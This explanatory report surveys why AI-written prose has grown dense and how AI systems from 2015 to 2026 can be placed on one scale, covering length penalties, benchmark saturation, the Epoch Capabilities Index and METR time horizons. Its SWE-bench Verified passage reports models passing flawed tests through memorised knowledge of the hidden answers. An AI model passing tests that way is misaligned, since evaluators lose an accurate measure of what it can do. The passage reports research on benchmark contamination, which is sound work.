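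Clark and colleagues compared the models' writing with film subtitles for conversation, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for programming, and 2,934 high-scoring student essays. In conversation, most of the nine larger models put related words farther apart, stacked more nouns and used more relative clauses without "that" than the subtitles did. In essays, all nine used more rare word sequences than the students and more often made things the subjects of verbs meant for living beings. The researchers made those last two comparisons only for the essays. Subtitles are also an imperfect baseline, because film characters speak in short sentences and rarely explain practical tasks.

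The other baseline was a paraphrase, produced by machine-translating each sentence into Japanese and back, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If a construction becomes less common in the paraphrase, the model could have expressed the same thing without it. For nearly all the larger models, the paraphrases contained fewer rare word sequences, nouns used as verbs and relative clauses without "that" than the original text. Translation programs tend to replace unusual wording with common wording, so they would probably simplify a good novelist's sentences as well. However, text from the two Llama models and the pretrained Olmo changed little. Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the pretrained model to the instruction-tuned one and again to the reasoning model, so something in later training seems to make the text denser.

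These results can be consistent with the evidence that models write too predictably, because a model can describe the same few events in increasingly unusual phrases. In Karouzos and colleagues' measurements of Olmo's stories, the variety of wording rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### What a length penalty does

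Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training for mathematics and code. A program that checks a final answer does not care whether anyone can read the explanation, and limits on length may favour compressed language. They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model. Its task was to turn a list of facts about an event into one English sentence, and its reward was

(1 if the sentence is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × number of tokens

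where λ sets the penalty for length. The model could write either "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote". Both are correct, but the first is one token shorter. With a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model, the ideal result of training multiplies the odds of the shorter version by

e^(λ × tokens saved / β)

If the model originally used each version half the time and β is 0.04, a λ of 0.01 should raise the share of the shorter version to 56%, and a λ of 0.1 should raise it to 92%.

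In the experiment, the models' preference for the shorter version rose with the penalty. Without the limit on drift, they left out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time at every penalty above zero, whereas people tend to include it when the words after it are hard to predict. The models also began to omit "that" in phrases such as "sure that", which their training had not included. Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only without the limit on drift.

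The experiment shows that a length penalty can change grammar even when no one asks for denser prose. It does not show that this happened to Claude or GPT-5.6, because the companies have not published the rewards they used. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose method is public, had no reward for brevity, and its chains of thought grew longer. Clark and colleagues also cite research in which preference training rewarded longer answers. The study used a model of 1.5 billion parameters that writes single sentences, so its results may not apply to chatbots that write essays, and it did not measure how difficult readers found the texts.

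Better reasoning also doesn't have to make prose dense. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5 but scored lower on the difficult features in 19 of 21 comparisons, and the difference was clear in eight of them.

### Where companies put their effort

Some of the weakness may come from neglect. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* describes a public developer meeting in January 2026 where a questioner told Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had "limited bandwidth" and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) adds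 that users had been complaining for weeks.

OpenAI's chief executive has little reason to invent a fault in his own product, so his account of the priorities is credible. It explains why nobody fixed the prose before the release, but not why the prose became worse. More attention to coding could have left writing unchanged, so either the new training must have harmed it or OpenAI must have dropped a step that had helped GPT-4.5.

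Jared Friedman makes a broader claim in *Requests for Startups*, the investment firm Y Combinator's list of ideas it would like founders to pursue. He writes that models have become worse at writing as they have improved at code and mathematics, and that they sound more robotic than those of 2024 and 2025. He calls the problem structural, because the rewards that make models good at code "flatten voice and style", and he expects large companies to choose coding over writing if they have to pick one. He gives no evidence, and he is making a case for new companies that his firm could fund.

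Altman's admission supports the claim for one model. Clark and colleagues' results give some indirect support, because the two Llama models, from 2024, used fewer of the difficult constructions than the larger models of 2026. But the Llama models are much smaller and come from another company, so age may not be the reason. The improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a company can reverse the trend. To test the claim properly, researchers would give the same requests to each company's leading models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 and have expert readers compare the results blind. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they might have to use text it wrote earlier.

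### Writing without experience

In *Why AI Can Never Replace Human Ingenuity*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, the critic Adam Kirsch suggests a more basic cause than training. He argues that people can find new ways to use language because they can draw on experiences that existing words do not fully capture. In his view, a language model can recombine conventions, but it has only words to work from and so cannot tell a fresh description from a stale one.

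ChatGPT's stories taught a lesson whatever prompt Kirsch tried. When he asked for a story about the triumph of evil, it wrote about a city called Vey, whose people give up their freedom to the keeper of a magic clock. He then asked for a more literary version and for one in the style of Jane Austen. The sentences grew longer and noble families appeared, but the plot and its moral stayed the same. Simpler requests produced stories about a frog who solves a mystery by listening and a lighthouse keeper who refuses a reward because helping people is enough.

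Kirsch's tests illustrate well a habit that other writers have noticed, but they can't establish its cause. A model that had learned from its raters to end on an uplifting note would produce the same stories. Kirsch also quotes ChatGPT's statement that "from the inside, there is no experience of style at all". This is weak evidence, because a chatbot generates descriptions of itself in the same way as it generates stories like the one about the frog.

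When Chakrabarty, Dhillon and their colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on one author's books, the experts' verdict reversed. This suggests that lack of experience is not the main reason for bad prose, because the fine-tuning gave the model only more text.

### Ability or default style?

The success of author-specific fine-tuning suggests that much of the weakness in short passages comes from a chatbot's default style. GPT-4o was trained on an enormous range of books and web pages, and later training made one polite, tidy style much more probable than the rest. Fine-tuning on a comparatively small set of books replaced that style. The prompted chatbots were given 20 excerpts from the same author and still wrote in their usual style, so the default can persist despite detailed instructions.

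Fine-tuning on good prose does not always improve a model's writing. When Rajendhran and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model simply to imitate the published short stories, its score on their rubric fell from 18.5 to −60.6, and its stories ran far beyond the requested length. The published stories came from 431 authors, so the model had no single style to learn. The model was also probably much smaller than GPT-4o, and may have lacked an ability that fine-tuning could bring out. An LLM judge gave the scores, but a drop this large is unlikely to reflect only the judge's taste.

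Kirsch also has a reasonable reply to the experiment with GPT-4o, since both the events and the style came from an author who had lived as well as written. The model could write convincing sentences for someone else's material, but nobody tested the separate abilities of choosing a subject, noticing the detail that matters and having a reason to tell the story. Researchers could ask fine-tuned models to invent complete stories, and have expert readers compare them with new stories by people given the same brief request. If the models still produced Elara's empty bed or a lighthouse keeper with a lesson to teach, better sentences would not be enough to make their stories good.

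## Can systems ten years apart be put on one scale?

Google's film-subtitle chatbot of 2015 had a perplexity of 17, and Google's Meena reached 10.2 in 2020. Lower is better, but these scores can't be compared directly because the first is per word, the second is per token, and the two models predicted different texts. Other direct comparisons across the decade have similar problems. Researchers have done better by linking many tests into one scale, though the two best-known scales start in 2019 at the earliest and barely cover conversation or prose.

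### Converting perplexity

The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model splits words into k tokens on average, then

perplexity per word = (perplexity per token)^k

At 1.3 tokens per word, a perplexity of 10 per token becomes 10^1.3, or about 20 per word, which is worse than 17. Meena's training data had 61 billion tokens for 40 billion words, or 1.525 tokens per word, so its perplexity of 10.2 per token becomes about 35 per word.

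Some texts are much harder to predict than others, so this doesn't make Meena half as good as the 2015 chatbot. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) trained the same kind of sequence-to-sequence network on three collections. Its perplexity was 42.8 on Switchboard (transcribed telephone calls), 59.5 on Ubuntu help chats and 70.8 on OpenSubtitles film subtitles. Vinyals and Le also used OpenSubtitles and reported 17. *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* (2019) prints that 17 in the same table as its own OpenSubtitles result of 11.7. The three papers may have prepared the subtitles differently, held back different films for testing, or used different vocabularies. A small vocabulary lowers perplexity because a network usually replaces every word outside it with one shared symbol, which is easier to predict than the word itself.

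To compare the two models fairly, researchers would give both the same text, add up each model's log probabilities, and divide by the number of words or characters instead of tokens. Google never released the 2015 model, so outside researchers can't do this.

### A chain through CleverBot

Another idea is to compare both systems with a third, the chatbot CleverBot. The 2015 film model beat CleverBot by about 83 rating points. In the Meena study, CleverBot had a sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) of 56%, compared with 79% for Meena.

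Linking these results means turning SSA into rating points, which takes an assumption. Suppose that every reply is either good or bad, that 79% of Meena's and 56% of CleverBot's are good, and that a judge picks the good reply if there is only one and otherwise declares a tie. Meena then wins 0.79 × 0.44 = 34.8% of comparisons and loses 0.21 × 0.56 = 11.8%. Its lead over CleverBot is

400 × log10(0.348/0.118) ≈ 188 points.

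Meena would therefore be 188 − 83 = 105 points ahead of the 2015 model and beat it about 65% of the time.

The same method places DialoGPT, Microsoft's much newer chatbot, 56 points behind CleverBot, based on its SSA of 48%. That is 139 points behind the 2015 model, which should therefore win 69% of comparisons between the two. Sedoc and Ungar had judges compare answers from these two systems and found no significant difference. Their sample was small, so the prediction could still be right, but their result doesn't clearly support it.

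The chain has a weak link at CleverBot, because almost everything about the comparison changed between the two studies:

| | 2015 comparison | Meena study |
|---|---|---|
| CleverBot | As it was in 2015 | Several years later, probably with more stored conversations |
| Test | 200 separate questions | Free conversation of 14 to 28 turns |
| Judges | Four people | Crowd workers |
| Judgement | Which of two answers is better | Whether each reply makes sense and is specific |

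CleverBot chooses its replies based on the whole conversation, so a change from single questions to long chats could affect it differently from its opponents. The SSA also averages two qualities, sensibleness and specificity. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* reports the same overall score for CleverBot and the chatbot Mitsuku, but Mitsuku's replies made sense more often and CleverBot's were more specific. Judges who cared mostly about sense would have rated Mitsuku higher.

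ELIZA, which served as a control in the recent Turing tests, would be a steadier link because its rules don't change, but its results could still vary with the judges and the length of the conversation. Chatbot Arena links systems far better, through many shared opponents and a single procedure, but it opened only in 2023.

### Running old and new systems on the same test

Researchers could rebuild the 2015 network and give it today's tests to see what a network of that design can do. The results wouldn't show exactly what the original could do, since earlier reconstructions did worse than Google's published answers. Most of the scores would also be zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) notes that two later models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. On a four-option multiple-choice test, both might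 score around 25% by guessing.

It's easier to give a new model the old test, because the 200 questions and the 2015 answers are public. A panel of judges could compare those answers with a 2026 model's without knowing which was which. This would show which answers people now prefer, but not by how much. If the new model won 198 of the 200 comparisons, its lead would be 400 × log10(198/2), or about 800 points. With 199 wins it would be about 920, and with 200 the formula gives no finite answer. The new model may also have seen the questions in its training data.

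A rebuilt network would be more useful for studying consistency. The same users could talk to it and to a current model for 20 turns each, and judges could count the contradictions. The result would apply only to the rebuilt network, but it would at least provide a modern comparison for inconsistency, the original's worst fault.

### Why tests expire

A test that separated the systems of 2015 can't separate those of 2025, because nearly all of the newer ones would get full marks. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark takes one to three years to saturate. In the meantime, models may learn the answers from their training data. Faulty questions also matter more as scores rise, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

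SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, had all of these problems. It gives a model 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model changes the project's code, and its solution must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three experts. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, only six percentage points higher than six months before. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the test.

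At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the fault report doesn't mention that name, so a correct repair fails unless the model happens to choose it. In another, the tests check for three faults when the report describes only one. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the leading model would have been within three points of it.

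A model can still pass a flawed problem if it has already learned what the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the six months of progress. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem description did not mention. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

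OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the problems for up to 15 turns each. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the details of one bug report and its fix when given only the problem's ID number. The questioning was meant to draw out memorized material, so it doesn't show how much memorization helped in ordinary runs. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

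FrontierMath's unpublished problems are better protected from contamination, but many contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch wrote on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in the three easier tiers, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed in the hardest. In total, Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

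FrontierMath's Tier 4 had 50 problems, 19 of which needed correction or removal. If all 19 had wrong answers in the key, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so its models' scores may not be fairly comparable with those of other companies' models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Since no single test lasts long enough, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many short-lived ones. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, predict a model's score on a benchmark with the formula

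score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty, and σ is the sigmoid function, as in preference training. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula resembles the one for Chatbot Arena's ratings, with a benchmark in place of the second model.

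Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them together until the predictions fit the scores as closely as possible. It doesn't need release dates or the amount of computation used in training.

An invented example shows how this links two models that share no test:

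| Model | Test X | Test Z |
|---|---|---|
| A (old) | 27% | Not run |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C (new) | Not run | 73% |

Working backwards from a score p means computing ln(p / (1 − p)), which is −1 for 27%, 2 for 88% and 1 for 73%. If both slopes are 1, test X places B 3 units above A, and test Z places C 2 units above B, so C is 5 units above A. The fit also predicts the scores missing from the table, about 2% for A on test Z and about 98% for C on test X. Neither score would be very informative, so the method needs B.

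The answer depends on the slopes. If test Z had a slope of 0.5, C would be 4 units above B and 7 above A. Three models are too few to determine the slopes, so the method needs many models that have taken several of the same tests. Slopes differ a good deal in practice. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 points on the index for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

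Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, as with Chatbot Arena's ratings, so Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch estimates that the best score on this scale has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

A single number can't describe every ability, but some evidence supports using one. Epoch AI reports that 17 benchmarks rank models fairly similarly, with a median correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different subject areas. However, newer models tend to be better at most things, so two benchmarks can rank models similarly without measuring the same ability. Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse than predicted at recognizing places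 in pictures.

### How far back the index goes

The main analysis by Ho and colleagues begins in 2023, because they had scores for only a few models from the previous four years. When they included those models, progress on the paper's scale averaged 0.42 units a year instead of 0.55. Extending the slower trend back to June 2015 would give the first neural chatbots a capability of about −1.6, but no test result supports that number. Epoch now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% for each model, and a network trained only on film subtitles would struggle to reach 10% on four of these benchmarks.

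The longer analysis puts the step from a GPT-3 model to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit, but many users had the opposite impression. Ho and colleagues suggest that people noticed less of a jump to GPT-5 because they had already seen several intermediate models, and they warn that the early estimates are unreliable. They also write that their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning, where reasoning models brought the largest gains, so a person who mostly chats with a model could reasonably find the earlier step larger.

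Only one of the 38 benchmarks, Lech Mazur Writing, scores creative stories. The index also requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out ratings based on pairwise votes, which researchers mostly use to compare conversation. A model could become much better at conversation or writing fiction with hardly any effect on its ECI.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organization, measures progress in a more familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time the model itself takes is not counted.

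The researchers first timed skilled people on the tasks. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), there were 170 of them, in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and a program could score them all. For each model, METR then fits a curve to its successes and failures, which has the form

P(success) = σ(β × (log2 h − log2 t))

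where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. This is the formula of the ECI again, except that a stopwatch supplies the difficulty.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. These two points imply a β of about 0.95. On that curve, the model would complete 96% of five-minute tasks but only 12% of four-hour ones. It would fail about half of 55-minute tasks, so a user can't rely on it for an hour's work.

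METR's series begins in 2019. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since then, and perhaps faster after 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is nearly six doublings in 29 months, or about one every five months. The same report gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected the values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%.

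The two scales broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that ECI capabilities accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons, using the conversion

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

For o3, with a capability of 2.51, this gives 108 minutes, close to the 110 or so that Kwa and colleagues measured. The agreement makes it less likely that either trend results from an odd choice of tests. But both scales rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so they could agree even if both fail to measure the same abilities.

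### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR estimates a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and needs tasks both shorter and longer than that to do so. The best models now complete most of METR's tasks, so METR must extend the curve of success rate against task length beyond its longest tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, there are ten of them, and the curve has the same slope as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. A model that completes six of the ten would have a horizon of about 22 hours, and one that completes eight would have a horizon of 44 hours, about twice as long.

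METR therefore treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026, it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates METR's trend, follows METR's rule of leaving such models out of the fit.

The shorter values have a different problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

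The best models passed through this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so the rapid doubling in those years probably overstates how much they improved. The same effect can't explain the later rise from about an hour to GPT-5's 214 minutes, because difficulty rises almost steadily above 30 minutes.

A time horizon for fiction would be hard to define. A novel may take a person two years, and a model can write as many words in an afternoon, but no program can check whether the model has completed the task. The 2015 chatbots would be equally hard to place on the scale, since they could only answer messages and could not run programs or edit files.

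### Fixed questions and changing judges

A scale for conversation or prose that covers many years could use the same principle as the ECI, with saved texts as the link. Researchers would give every model the same set of requests, keep the answers, and have each new panel of judges rate some old answers along with the new ones. Otherwise, a change in the judges' standards could look like a change in the models. Suppose a panel in 2020 gave one chatbot 60 points out of 100, and a panel in 2026 gave a newer one 70. The gain appears to be 10 points, but if the 2026 panel gives the older chatbot's saved answers only 45, the gain is 25 points by that panel's standards.

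Sedoc and Ungar put systems about five years apart on one scale for single questions, using the same judges for answers from 2015 and from chatbots of about 2020. Clark and colleagues gave 14 models the same seven school essays, but those models span only about two years, and the researchers counted difficult constructions instead of judging the writing. The 200 answers from 2015 could still start a longer series of comparisons. Prose has no equally good starting point, because the chatbots of 2015 wrote only a sentence or two at a time.
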